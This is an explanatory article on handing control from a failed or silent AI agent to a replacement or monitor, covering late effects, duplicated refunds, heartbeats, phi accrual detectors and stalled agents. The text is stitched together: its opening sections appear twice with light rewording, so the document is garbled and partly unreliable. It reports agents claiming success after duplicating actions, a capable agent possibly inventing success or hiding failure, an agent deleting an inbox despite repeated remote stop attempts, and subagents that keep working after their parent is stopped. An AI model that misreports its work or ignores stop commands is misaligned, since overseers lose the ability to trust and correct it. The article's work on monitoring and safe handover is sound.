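# Safe handover of control from a failed or unresponsive AI agent to a replacement or monitor

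## Why a silent agent may still act

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out through a software tool and using the result to choose the next one. When an agent stops responding partway through a task, a person or another program may have to take over. The handover is safe if the replacement can finish the work without the first agent interfering with it or repeating it. This is hard to ensure because silence is weak evidence that an agent has stopped. The agent may have crashed, but it may also be slow or cut off from the network, in which case it can still send a payment or overwrite a file after its replacement has begun.

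The *old agent* is the one that held the task and now appears to have failed, whether or not it is still running. The *successor* is whoever takes over. A *monitor* is a separate component that watches the old agent and may start a takeover or take control itself.

### Agents, effects and commit points

An agent works in steps, each consisting of one call to the language model and any tool calls the model generates. The agent then adds the results to the model's input and begins the next step. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) logged about 4,300 sessions of everyday work with coding agents and found that a user request took 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls on average. An agent can therefore fall silent at many points, and it matters a great deal which one.

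Many tool calls only read something, but others have an *effect*, meaning that they change something outside the agent, such as a bank balance, a file or a customer's inbox. Every effect has a *commit point*, the moment after which the sender can no longer withdraw it. Khan (2026) gives two examples in *Stop Means Stop*, an e-mail handed off for delivery and the request that captures a payment. The commit point can come before the effect itself. Once a refund request is on its way to the payment service, switching off the sender does not stop the refund, even if the money has yet to move. Reversing the effect afterwards is often impossible too, because, as *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out, the agent does not own the systems it has changed.

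A *late effect* is an effect of the old agent that occurs after the handover. Late effects can occur without an unusual failure. Khan tested six widely used open-source agent frameworks and found that none reliably prevented a run from having effects after it was paused, cancelled or timed out.

The successor may be a second agent, the monitor or a person. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes a system in which a manager agent can cancel a worker that keeps hitting the same error, kill its process and replan the work. Many monitors don't take over the work themselves, such as the automated systems in Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, which halt the agent or call in a human. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, ran to the computer on which her OpenClaw agent was deleting her inbox. She had already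 tried repeatedly to stop it remotely, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

### One refund and four histories

Agent A handles refunds for an online shop. It accepts a request to refund a customer $150, records that it is about to contact the payment service, and then stops responding. An operator assigns the unfinished job to agent B, which must work from the customer's file and A's last note. At least four different sequences of events are consistent with that evidence.

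- A crashed before it sent the request. No refund exists and none is coming, so B should send one.
- A crashed after the refund went through. B should send nothing, record that the customer has the money and close the case.
- A has stalled with the request unsent, and will send it on resuming. B should first make sure that A can no longer send, and only then send the refund itself.
- A is healthy, but its replies get lost on the way. It has sent the refund or soon will. B should leave the job alone while someone repairs the connection.

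The table shows how many refunds the customer ends up with under three rules that B might follow. The right number is one.

| What happened to A | B sends at once | B assumes that A sent it | B checks the payment record and sends if it finds no refund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crashed before sending | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Crashed after the refund | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Stalled, sends later | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Healthy, replies lost | 2 | 1 | 1 or 2 |

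Every column has at least one wrong total. Assuming that A sent the refund gives the right total in three of the four rows, but after a plain crash the customer never gets the money. Checking first is sensible, but it fails when A sends the refund after the check.

B might also try to start over by reversing A's refund and issuing its own. If A never sent a refund, the reversal takes $150 from a customer who had received nothing. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, call this an orphaned compensation. They also stress that "unknown" describes the observer's knowledge. The refund either happened or it did not, and B lacks the evidence to tell which.

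A cleverer rule does not help if B can only observe and send. Li (2026) proves this in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* for a request still travelling through the network, and the proof carries over to the refund. Suppose that B's rule depends only on what B observes, and that it always gets the customer paid within some time T when A crashed before sending. B must then send the refund before T. If A has instead stalled and will resume only after T, B observes the same things until then, so it sends the refund at the same moment, and A later sends another. A stalled agent and a request in transit are equivalent for B, but an operator can stop the agent and cannot recall the request.

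The proof does not rule out every solution. If A's request is certain to take effect within a known time or not at all, B can wait that long and then check. Otherwise, B's judgement is not enough. Either somebody has to stop A before it sends the request, or the payment service has to refuse A's request or recognise the second request as a repeat, usually by an idempotency key (a label that both requests carry).

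Li also tested nine recent models on simulated services. When the original action had gone through and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked for it before retrying. When the original was still in transit, the same models duplicated it in 56% of episodes, because their checks could not find it yet. In pairs of cases that differed only in whether the action had taken place, the models could not tell which case they were in. Their first move after the timeout was the same 87% of the time, about as often as in two runs of the same case. Agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something, which made the damage easy to miss.

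Test scores can mislead for the same reason. An agent that always retries scores very well if the test contains only crashes before sending. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) avoids this problem by replaying each decision in every hidden world that fits what the agent observed.

### Duplicated and conflicting effects

Two refunds are a *duplicated* effect, in which one intended action takes place twice. This is the most familiar kind of damage. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) injected crashes and replays into an agent's tool calls. Three simpler set-ups kept no lasting record reserving an action before sending it, and each repeated the effect in 117 of 200 cases. A fuller set-up, with such a record and a target that recognised repeats, produced no duplicates.

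*Conflicting* effects are different actions that should not both stand. Suppose B reads the complaint, decides that a replacement item would serve the customer better than money, and ships one. A then resumes and sends the refund. Either action alone would have been reasonable, but the customer now has both. A search for repeated requests would not catch this, so the shop has to make sure that only one agent can act on the order. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of two coding agents that start from the same old version of shared work and publish incompatible updates to it.

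### Moving too early and waiting too long

If B takes over from A too early, it may duplicate or contradict what A is still doing, but if it waits too long, the customer goes without the money. Computer scientists call avoiding the first problem *safety*, meaning that nothing bad happens, and avoiding the second *liveness*, meaning that the work eventually gets done. Either is easy to achieve alone; for example, a shop could avoid paying any refund twice by never paying refunds.

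In Li's experiments, a policy of waiting two minutes before checking got the action done exactly once in 99% of episodes when the original request always landed after 90 seconds. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, a five-minute wait achieved this in 67% of episodes. A one-hour wait raised that to 84% but took about 50 simulated minutes per episode. Waiting therefore works well if the longest possible delay is short and known, but is otherwise slow and only partly effective.

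Such delays also happen in real systems. In a 2016 essay on distributed locks, Martin Kleppmann describes a GitHub incident in which the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds, and notes that programs can freeze for minutes while they reclaim memory. Checking that a program is still in charge just before it writes is not enough, because the program may freeze between the check and the write. Kleppmann considers a timeout used as a failure detector (a mechanism that infers failure from silence) only a guess. He concludes from the theory that safety should hold however bad the timing gets, and that only liveness (whether the system eventually makes progress) may depend on timeouts. For the shop, a wrong guess about A may delay the customer's refund but must never cause it to be paid twice.

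How much delay is worth accepting depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kleppmann contrasts a duplicate e-mail notification, a minor nuisance, with a corrupted file or the wrong dose of a drug. A shop might reasonably tolerate an occasional second e-mail but hold every refund until it knows what A did.

### Why agents make an old problem harder

Most of the remedies for lost replies and stalled machines come from engineers of databases and payment systems. These remedies assume that programs behave predictably. Steinder and Franke (2026) argue in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that agents break this assumption because the same input can lead to different actions, and nobody knows in advance how long a run will take.

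The first difficulty is telling a long step from a failure. Tool calls in the TraceLab sessions lasted anywhere from milliseconds to hours, and the 4% that ran for more than a minute accounted for 85% of all tool time. According to *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026), the command is a poor guide to how long a long call will take. Whole turns also vary widely. Anthropic reported a median of about 45 seconds for its coding agent Claude Code, while the longest one in a thousand had grown to more than 45 minutes by January 2026. Ten minutes of silence may therefore mean that the agent has crashed or that it is running a large test suite. An operator also can't rely on telling the agent when to report back. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work for a set time, and Claude Fable 5.1 missed it by a typical factor of 2.9, although GPT-6 Astra came within a factor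 of 1.2.

Agents also do not repeat their plans word for word. A conventional program restarted from its log will usually issue the same request again, which gives the receiving service a chance to recognise it, but an agent works out the task afresh. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows that agents choose similar kinds of action from run to run but vary the order. Trofimov and Novikov's *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) examined 1,897 cases in which code written by an agent failed after some of its changes may already have taken effect. In 70.6% of them, the agent rewrote the code and issued those changes again. Among sampled runs that were confirmed to be partly completed, the paper estimates that about a quarter of the recoveries did harm. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated an effect, while the rest deleted user data or did something new and wrong,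 such as ordering the wrong product.

That estimate comes from one simulated benchmark, mostly from its shopping application, and few of the runs used 2026 models, so the exact rate may not carry over. The agents were also continuing their own work and could see an error message. A successor that takes over another agent's half-finished job and gets no response from it has less information, so I would not expect it to do better.

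## Why a silent agent may still act

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out through a software tool and using the result to choose the next one. If an agent stops responding partway through a task, a person or another program may have to take over. The handover is safe if the replacement can finish the work without the first agent interfering with it or repeating it. This is hard to ensure because silence is weak evidence that an agent has stopped. The agent may have crashed, but it may also be slow or cut off from the network, in which case it can still send a payment or overwrite a file after its replacement has begun.

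The *old agent* is the agent that held the task and now appears to have failed, whether or not it is still running. The *successor* is whatever takes over. A *monitor* is a separate component that watches the old agent and may start a takeover or take control itself.

### Agents, effects and commit points

An agent works in steps, each consisting of one call to the language model and any tool calls in the model's output. The results become part of the model's input for the next step. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) logged about 4,300 sessions of everyday work with coding agents and found that a user request took 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls on average. An agent can therefore fall silent at many different points, and it matters a great deal which one.

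Many tool calls only read something, but others have an *effect*, which means they change something outside the agent, such as a bank balance, a file or a customer's inbox. Every effect has a *commit point*, the moment after which the sender can no longer withdraw it. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, gives the examples of an e-mail handed off for delivery and the request that captures a payment. The commit point can come before the effect. Once a refund request is on its way to the payment service, switching off the sender won't stop the refund, even if the money hasn't moved yet. The effect often can't be reversed afterwards either, because, as *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out, the agent does not own the systems it has changed.

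A *late effect* is an effect of the old agent that occurs after the handover. Late effects can happen without an unusual failure. Khan tested six widely used open-source agent frameworks and found that none reliably stopped a run from having effects after it was paused, cancelled or timed out.

The successor may be a second agent, the monitor or a person. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes a system in which a manager agent can cancel a worker that keeps hitting the same error, kill its process and replan the work. Many monitors do less than take over. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes automated systems that halt the agent or call in a human. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had to intervene herself when her OpenClaw agent was deleting her inbox. She tried repeatedly to stop it remotely, according to the OECD's AI incident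 database entry *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), and then ran to the computer on which it was running, as Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune.

### One refund and four histories

Agent A handles refunds for an online shop. It accepts a request to refund a customer $150, notes that it is about to contact the payment service, and then goes silent. An operator assigns the unfinished job to agent B, which has only the customer's file and A's last note to work from. At least four different sequences of events are consistent with that evidence.

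- A crashed before it sent the request. No refund exists and none is coming, so B should send one.
- A crashed after the refund went through. B should send nothing, record that the customer has the money and close the case.
- A has stalled with the request unsent, and will send it on resuming. B should first make sure that A can no longer send, and only then send the refund itself.
- A is healthy, but its replies get lost on the way. It has sent the refund or soon will. B should leave the job alone while someone repairs the connection.

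The table shows how many refunds the customer ends up with under three rules that B might follow. The right number is one.

| What happened to A | B sends at once | B assumes that A sent it | B checks the payment record and sends if it finds no refund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crashed before sending | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Crashed after the refund | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Stalled, sends later | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Healthy, replies lost | 2 | 1 | 1 or 2 |

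Every column has at least one wrong total. Assuming that A sent the refund gives the right total in three of the four rows, but if A simply crashed without sending it, the customer never gets the money. Checking first is sensible, but it fails when A sends the refund after the check.

B might also try to reverse A's refund and issue its own. If A never sent one, the reversal takes $150 from a customer who had received nothing. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, call this an orphaned compensation. They also stress that "unknown" describes only the observer's position, since the refund either happened or did not, and B lacks the evidence to tell which.

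If B can only observe and send, no rule can guarantee that the customer is refunded exactly once. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) gives a short proof for a request still travelling through the network, and the proof carries over to a stalled agent. Suppose B's rule depends only on what B observes and always gets the customer paid within some time T if A crashed before sending. B must then send the refund before T. If A has instead stalled and resumes only after T, B observes the same things until then, so it still sends the refund, and A later sends another. A delayed request presents B with the same problem, except that an operator can stop a stalled agent but cannot recall a request in transit.

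The proof still allows some solutions. If A's request is certain to take effect within a known time or not at all, B can wait that long and then check. Otherwise, better judgement by B isn't enough. Somebody must stop A before it sends the request, or the payment service must either refuse A's request or recognise the second request as a repeat, usually by an idempotency key (a label that both requests carry).

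Li also tested nine recent models on simulated services. When the original action had gone through and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before acting again. When the original was still in transit, the same models duplicated it in 56% of episodes, because checking found nothing yet. The models could not tell whether the action had taken place. In pairs of cases that differed only in this respect, their first move after the timeout was the same 87% of the time, about as often as in two runs of the same case. Agents also reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action, which made the damage easy to miss.

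Test scores can mislead for the same reason. An agent that always retries scores very well if the test contains only crashes before sending. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) avoids this problem by replaying each decision in every hidden world that fits what the agent observed.

### Duplicated and conflicting effects

A *duplicated* effect occurs when one intended action takes place twice, as with the two refunds. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, injected crashes and replays into an agent's tool calls. Three simpler set-ups kept no lasting record reserving an action before sending it, and each repeated the effect in 117 of 200 cases. A fuller set-up, with such a record and a target that recognised repeats, repeated it in none.

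*Conflicting* effects are different actions that should not both stand. Suppose that B reads the complaint, decides that a replacement would serve the customer better than a refund, and ships one. A then resumes and sends the refund. Each action was reasonable on its own, but the customer now has both. A search for repeated requests would not catch this, so the shop has to make sure that only one agent can act on the order. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of two coding agents that start from the same old version of shared work and publish incompatible updates to it.

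### Moving too early and waiting too long

If B takes over too early, it may duplicate or contradict what A is still doing, but if it waits too long, the customer goes without the refund. Computer scientists call these two goals *safety*, meaning that nothing bad happens, and *liveness*, meaning that the work eventually gets done. Either is easy to achieve alone. For example, a shop could avoid paying any refund twice by never paying refunds at all.

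In Li's experiments, when the original request always took effect after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking got the action done exactly once in 99% of episodes. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, a five-minute wait achieved this in 67% of episodes. A one-hour wait raised the figure to 84% but took about 50 simulated minutes per episode. Waiting therefore works well if the longest possible delay is short and known, but is otherwise slow and only partly effective.

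Long delays also occur outside simulations. In a 2016 essay on distributed locks, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann describes an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds, and notes that programs sometimes freeze for minutes while they reclaim memory. A program cannot protect itself by checking that it is still in charge just before it writes, because it may freeze between the check and the write. Kleppmann considers a timeout used as a failure detector (a mechanism that infers failure from silence) to be only a guess. He concludes from the theory that safety should hold however bad the timing gets, and that only liveness may depend on timeouts. For the shop, a wrong guess about A may delay the customer's refund but must never cause it to be paid twice.

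The acceptable delay depends on the action's effect. Kleppmann contrasts a duplicate e-mail notification, a minor nuisance, with a corrupted file or the wrong dose of a drug. A shop might reasonably tolerate an occasional duplicate e-mail but hold every refund until it knows what A did.

### Why agents make an old problem harder

Most remedies for lost replies and stalled machines come from engineers of databases and payment systems, who have long dealt with these problems. They developed these remedies for programs that behave predictably. Steinder and Franke (2026) argue in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that agents break this assumption, because the same input can lead to a different course of action and nobody knows in advance how long a run will take.

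When an agent goes silent, it is hard to tell a long step from a failure. Tool calls in the TraceLab sessions lasted anywhere from milliseconds to hours, and the 4% that ran for more than a minute accounted for 85% of all tool time. *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026) reports that the command alone does not determine how long a call will last. Whole turns also vary. Anthropic reported a median of about 45 seconds for its coding agent Claude Code, while the longest 0.1% of turns had grown to more than 45 minutes by January 2026. Ten minutes of silence may therefore mean a crash or a large test suite. Operators cannot rely on giving the agent a set working time, either. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents could work for a set time, and Claude Fable 5.1 missed it by a typical factor of 2.9, although GPT-6 Astra managed a factor of 1.2.

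A conventional program restarted from its log will usually issue the same request again, which gives the receiving service a chance to recognise it. An agent may also plan the task afresh and not repeat its earlier plan exactly. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows that agents choose similar kinds of action from run to run but vary the order. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined 1,897 cases where code written by an agent failed after some of its changes may already have taken effect. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent rewrote the code and issued those changes again. The researchers estimate that about a quarter of the recoveries did harm where they could confirm that a change had taken effect. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated an effect, and the rest deleted user data or did something new and wrong, such as ordering the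 wrong product.

That estimate comes from one simulated benchmark, mostly from its shopping application, and few of the runs used 2026 models, so the exact rate may differ in other settings. It also concerns agents that continued their own work and could see an error message. A successor that takes over a half-finished job knowing only that the previous agent stopped responding has less information, and there is little reason to expect it to do better.

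Finally, an agent can start subagents, which may keep working after it crashes. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, coordinating through a shared database. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reported that about 750 of them split the hardest part into a tree of 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep. Agents at the bottom of such a tree may still be working after the agent at the top has been stopped.

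If A sent its refund through one payment provider and B uses another, the second provider has no record of the first refund. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) reports tests of this situation, in which an action had gone through, the reply never came and the restarted system had kept no lasting record. In these tests, recovering through a different provider duplicated the action every time, even when each provider filtered out repeats among its own requests.

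### The stages of a handover

Putting B in charge is therefore only part of the job. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes, a new attempt can hold full authority while the old attempt's request is still on its way. A complete handover begins with suspecting that A has failed and appointing exactly one successor. The services that A was using must then refuse its late requests. They can recognise these by a fencing token, a number that goes up with each change of control. Someone must also stop A's remaining processes and withdraw its credentials and any authority it passed to subagents. After that, B can safely resume only once it knows whether the customer already has the $150 and has a reliable record of the rest of the work.

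## Deciding that an agent has failed

Before anyone can replace agent A, someone has to decide that it has failed. Operators usually leave this decision to a failure detector, which monitors each agent for signals that it is still running and flags it as a suspected failure if they stop. These flags are guesses, and some are based on much stronger evidence than others.

### Heartbeats and timeouts

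The simplest sign that an agent is still running is a *heartbeat*, a short message it sends at regular intervals. The monitor restarts a clock each time a heartbeat arrives, and treats the agent as possibly failed if the clock reaches a set limit, the *timeout*. If A sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, a 12-second timeout catches a crash quickly, but a single lost message makes a healthy agent appear to have crashed. A five-minute timeout causes few such false alarms but leaves the customer waiting for five minutes after a real crash.

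Engineers therefore judge a detector by both its detection time and its rate of mistakes. Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini (2026), in *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?*, compared 13 detectors on a real network and found that none was best in every setting. When the limit on detection time was half a second, a detector called 2W was among the best choices in 12 of 16 comparisons. It compares each delay with both a short and a long history, so it reacts to sudden changes while still accounting for the normal pattern. Under tighter limits, the best choice depended much more on the circumstances. These differences amount to fractions of a second, so for an agent whose ordinary steps can last minutes, it matters more what a heartbeat is evidence of.

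### Why no detector can be perfect

Computer scientists call a system *asynchronous* if there is no limit on how long a message or a computing step may take. In such a system, no detector can reliably tell whether a program has crashed or is only slow. The reasoning is much like Li's proof about the refund. If a monitor always suspects a crashed agent after some finite silence, it will also suspect a healthy agent that stays silent slightly longer. A monitor that never made this mistake would have to wait forever for a crashed agent.

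Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, asked what a detector that makes mistakes is still good for. They describe detectors by two properties:

- *Completeness* is about catching crashes. In its strong form, every working process eventually suspects every crashed process, and never stops suspecting it.
- *Accuracy* is about avoiding false suspicions. In its strong form, no process suspects another before it crashes.

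Completeness and accuracy are each useless alone, because a detector can be complete by permanently suspecting every process, or accurate by never suspecting any. A perfect detector, which combines the strong forms of both, is impossible in an asynchronous system. Chandra and Toueg therefore also define *eventual* accuracy, which permits any number of false suspicions as long as they stop at some point. In the weakest version, false suspicions only have to stop for one working process.

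Many real systems come close to this by having the monitor withdraw its suspicion when a suspected process sends a heartbeat, then lengthen the timeout for that process. If delays have an upper limit, even an unknown one, the timeout eventually exceeds it and the false suspicions stop. AI agents fit this assumption poorly, because the next build or test suite may always take longer than any before it. Each extension also makes the next real crash slower to detect.

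Even the weakest of these detectors lets a group of machines agree on a single decision, such as which agent should succeed A, provided that a majority of the machines keep working. If the detector malfunctions indefinitely, the machines may never decide, but Chandra and Toueg show that they will not reach different decisions. This guarantee covers only the decision, and choosing B does not stop A from sending its refund.

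An older system called Isis instead crashed any process it wrongly suspected of having failed, which made the suspicion true. The equivalent here would be to kill A whenever the monitor suspects it has failed. That works only if the monitor can reach all of A's processes.

### Degrees of suspicion

A timeout turns a gradually lengthening silence into a sudden verdict. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The φ Accrual Failure Detector*, proposed a detector that instead outputs a number, φ (phi), which grows as the silence continues. Each application then chooses its own threshold. If *t* is the time since the last heartbeat, then

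φ(t) = −log₁₀ P(the next heartbeat comes later than t).

The detector estimates this probability from recent intervals between heartbeats, assuming they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If A's heartbeats arrive every 10 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, a silence of 16 seconds is three standard deviations above the mean. About 0.135% of a healthy agent's intervals would be at least that long, so φ = −log₁₀(0.00135) ≈ 2.9.

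| Silence | Chance that a healthy agent is silent for longer | φ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 s | 50% | 0.3 |
| 12 s | 16% | 0.8 |
| 14 s | 2.3% | 1.6 |
| 16 s | 0.135% | 2.9 |
| 18 s | 0.003% | 4.5 |

The scale adapts to how much the agent's timing varies. If the standard deviation were 5 seconds, the same 16 seconds of silence would give a φ of only 0.9. A φ of 3 means that a healthy agent would stay silent this long one time in a thousand. It does not give the probability that the agent has crashed, which also depends on how common crashes are.

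The value is also only as accurate as the assumed bell curve. Hayashibara and colleagues sent about ten heartbeats a second from Switzerland to Japan for a week, during which neither machine failed. The network lost only 0.4% of the messages, but many were lost in bursts, and the longest burst blocked a healthy machine's heartbeats for about two minutes. A bell curve fitted to intervals of a tenth of a second gives such a gap almost no probability, so any usable threshold would have produced a false suspicion. According to the formula, a threshold of 8 should produce only one mistake in 100 million intervals, but raising it from 8 to 12 still noticeably reduced mistakes, because single lost heartbeats were far more common than the curve predicts.

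Apache Pekko, a toolkit for distributed programs, still uses this method. Its *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* applies the same formula to heartbeats that arrive every second by default. The method is useful for ranking suspicions, but the probabilities it produces are not reliable as exact values.

### Alive but stuck

A heartbeat shows only that the part of the program that sends it is running. If a separate thread (a strand of the program that runs alongside the main one) sends it, the heartbeat can continue while the agent's main loop is stuck. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, October 16, 2026) proposes a way to make this problem visible. Agents send short status messages to a server, which independently determines whether each agent is alive and passes the result to operators and other programs. The proposal is an early draft without test results, but it details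 what a monitor could check besides elapsed time.

Each agent declares a heartbeat interval of between one second and five minutes. If the server receives nothing from the agent for 2.5 intervals, it marks the agent as *unreachable*. The factor of 2.5 allows for one lost heartbeat and some network delay. In the draft's example, a web-browsing agent with a 10-second interval sends its last message at 17:01:39, and the server marks it unreachable 25 seconds later. The server should keep displaying the agent's last known task but label it as stale.

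The heartbeat can carry a progress counter to catch an agent that is alive but stuck. The agent raises the counter whenever it completes a step, such as a model call or a tool call, and declares in advance how long it may go without doing so. If the counter does not change for that long during a task, the server marks the agent as *stalled*, even though heartbeats keep arriving. Tasks that are waiting for an approval, for input or for another agent are exempt. An agent can also declare a maximum duration for a single task. Gosmar and colleagues advise against one limit for a whole deployment, since generating images can take far longer than generating text.

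These rules have two weaknesses. The draft recommends sending heartbeats from the main loop, so that they stop when the loop does. But a loop that stops to wait for a ten-minute build can't send heartbeats, and the server may mark a healthy agent as unreachable. The developer has to write the loop so that it keeps running during long calls. The counter also doesn't detect an agent that repeats the same useless search forever, because each search is a completed step.

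Other components can contribute evidence:

- The server may send a probe to an agent that has missed its deadline, if the agent offers an address for this. An answer does not clear the agent. It only suggests that the fault lies in the agent's reporting.
- A supervisor that runs the agent's process can report a crash, which overrides what the agent last said about itself.
- Peers can report that their calls to the agent keep timing out. The server shows these reports next to the agent's own account but does not let them replace it.

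The draft leaves open whether several peers who agree should be able to change an agent's status. Their agreement would mean little if they all depended on the same broken network link.

An unreachable agent can also return, and the server has to restore its status as soon as the agent sends any message. That is correct for a status display, since the agent is evidently alive. But if B has taken over the refund in the meantime, the display now shows two healthy agents working on the same job. The protocol carries only status reports, so the server can't use it to tell A that B has replaced it.

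### False alarms in long tasks

Even if an operator sets a time limit that only 1% of healthy steps exceed, a long task is likely to trigger a false alarm, because every step is another chance for one. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task of *n* steps is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For 200 steps, this is about 87%, and a task of that length produces two false alarms on average.

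| Healthy steps that exceed the limit | 20-step task | 200-step task | 1,000-step task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 18% | 87% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |

To keep the chance of wrongly declaring a healthy agent failed below 5% over 200 steps, the operator would need a time limit that only about one healthy step in 3,900 exceeds. That limit may be hours long, because a few steps last much longer than the rest. A one-minute limit would be far too short for the coding sessions in TraceLab, where 4% of tool calls took longer.

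Most alarms would also be false. If one task in ten hangs, ten tasks of 200 steps would produce about 20 false alarms and one true one, so a monitor that replaced the agent at every alarm would be wrong about 95% of the time.

The calculation would overstate the risk to a typical task if slow steps came in clusters, since the false alarms would then fall on fewer tasks. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) timed the steps of a coding agent and found almost no correlation between the lengths of consecutive steps, which supports the assumption of independence. However, the test used a small, fast model on small projects. The paper also warns against moving a monitor from one setting to another. The monitor it studied would sound a constant alarm at this agent's pace of one step every one to five seconds, but would stay silent with more than a minute between steps, as is common with builds and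 human approvals.

### Evidence beyond the clock

A monitor can judge more accurately whether an agent has failed if it checks what the agent is waiting for and what it has changed. The table shows how four common situations differ, assuming the agent sends heartbeats and a progress counter as in the draft protocol.

| Situation | Heartbeats | Progress counter | Further evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
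| Long model call or tool call | Continue | Stands still | The agent has reported which call it is making, or the tool is using processor time |
| Wait for approval | Continue | Stands still | A request for approval is open and unanswered |
| Loop | Continue | Rises | The agent repeats its actions and changes nothing |
| Hang | Continue or stop | Stands still | The process is idle, or is waiting for input that nobody will send |

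A wait for approval is the easiest delay to recognise, as long as the agent records it. Replacing the agent would not help, because the replacement would need the same approval. A long model call is harder to tell from a hang, because the agent's computer is idle in both cases and only the company that runs the model can see whether the model is still working on the reply.

For tools that run on the agent's computer, the operating system provides better evidence. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies commands that wait for input nobody provides, such as a password. It identifies 1,345 calls that waited for input in three public collections of agent runs. A monitor that reads the command's output may miss the request for input, and one that acts on silence may kill a command that is still computing. The paper's tool instead checks what each process is waiting for. It reports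 a wait if, for one second, a process has been trying to read from an input that only the agent can supply, while producing no output and using almost no processor time. In the paper's tests, the tool caught 85.0% of the waits with no false positives. However, it detects only one cause of silence and requires access to the machine.

The same study shows that existing time limits are crude. Among eight widely used agent programs, mini-SWE-agent kills a command after 30 seconds, Claude Code moves it to the background after 120 seconds, and three others set no limit at all. In a commercial team's records of 52,953 shell commands, 81 ended at a time limit. Two reviewers agreed that 27 of these were loops the agent had written to wait for a build or another unfinished job.

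Most systems detect unintended loops by looking for repeated actions. The software in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reminds the agent after five identical tool calls and ends the run after eight identical failures. Any change to a call resets the count, so an agent that keeps rewording the same search goes undetected. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) describes a more flexible method that reduces each action to a simplified signature and also looks for agents that alternate between the same few actions.

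A monitor can also check whether the agent has changed anything. The system in *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) ends a run after six identical turns that leave no lasting change in the project's files or shared notes. If the turns differ but still change nothing, it only issues a notice every 15 turns, because an agent may have good reason to read for a long time or wait for a big job. This seems right, since repetition without any result is much better evidence of failure than a lack of results alone.

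Developers can find some loops before an agent runs. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops without an effective limit. Their tool flagged 74, and manual review confirmed 68. These figures do not measure how many loops the tool missed. The tool also cannot detect an agent that makes no progress for reasons not visible in the code.

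The agent's own account is weaker evidence. Steinder and Franke point out that conventional programs report their status faithfully, whereas a capable agent under pressure may invent a success or hide a failure. Status labels can also mislead when the agent doesn't intend to deceive. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) notes that OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, records a task as finished whenever the model replies with text and no tool call, so a model that pauses to describe its progress would appear to be done.

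Researchers have also looked for signs of failure inside the model. Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Cognitive Companion*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small model, Gemma 4 E4B, to detect when it was looping, drifting off the task or stuck. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It had only 35 examples with approximate labels, so the result is little more than a reason to test the idea. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which commercial providers usually don't offer.

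### Acting on a suspicion

A monitor can respond differently depending on how strongly it suspects a failure. Hayashibara and colleagues give the example of a master program that hands out jobs to workers. At a low level of suspicion, it stops sending new jobs to a worker. At a moderate level, it cancels the worker's unfinished jobs and gives them to others, and at a high level it removes the worker. The shop could likewise stop giving A new cases after a short silence, then let B read the customer's file and prepare to take over. Both steps are easy to undo if A returns.

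Wrongly handing over the refund itself could cause it to be paid twice, whereas a master program that wrongly reassigns a calculation only makes two machines do the same sum, which harms nobody.

The best response also depends on why the agent failed. *Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically restarts faulty agents, except those whose code fails to compile, since a restart would not fix them. After repeated crashes, the system waits up to an hour between attempts, because the cause is often a temporary outage elsewhere. A replacement that depended on the same broken service would also fail.

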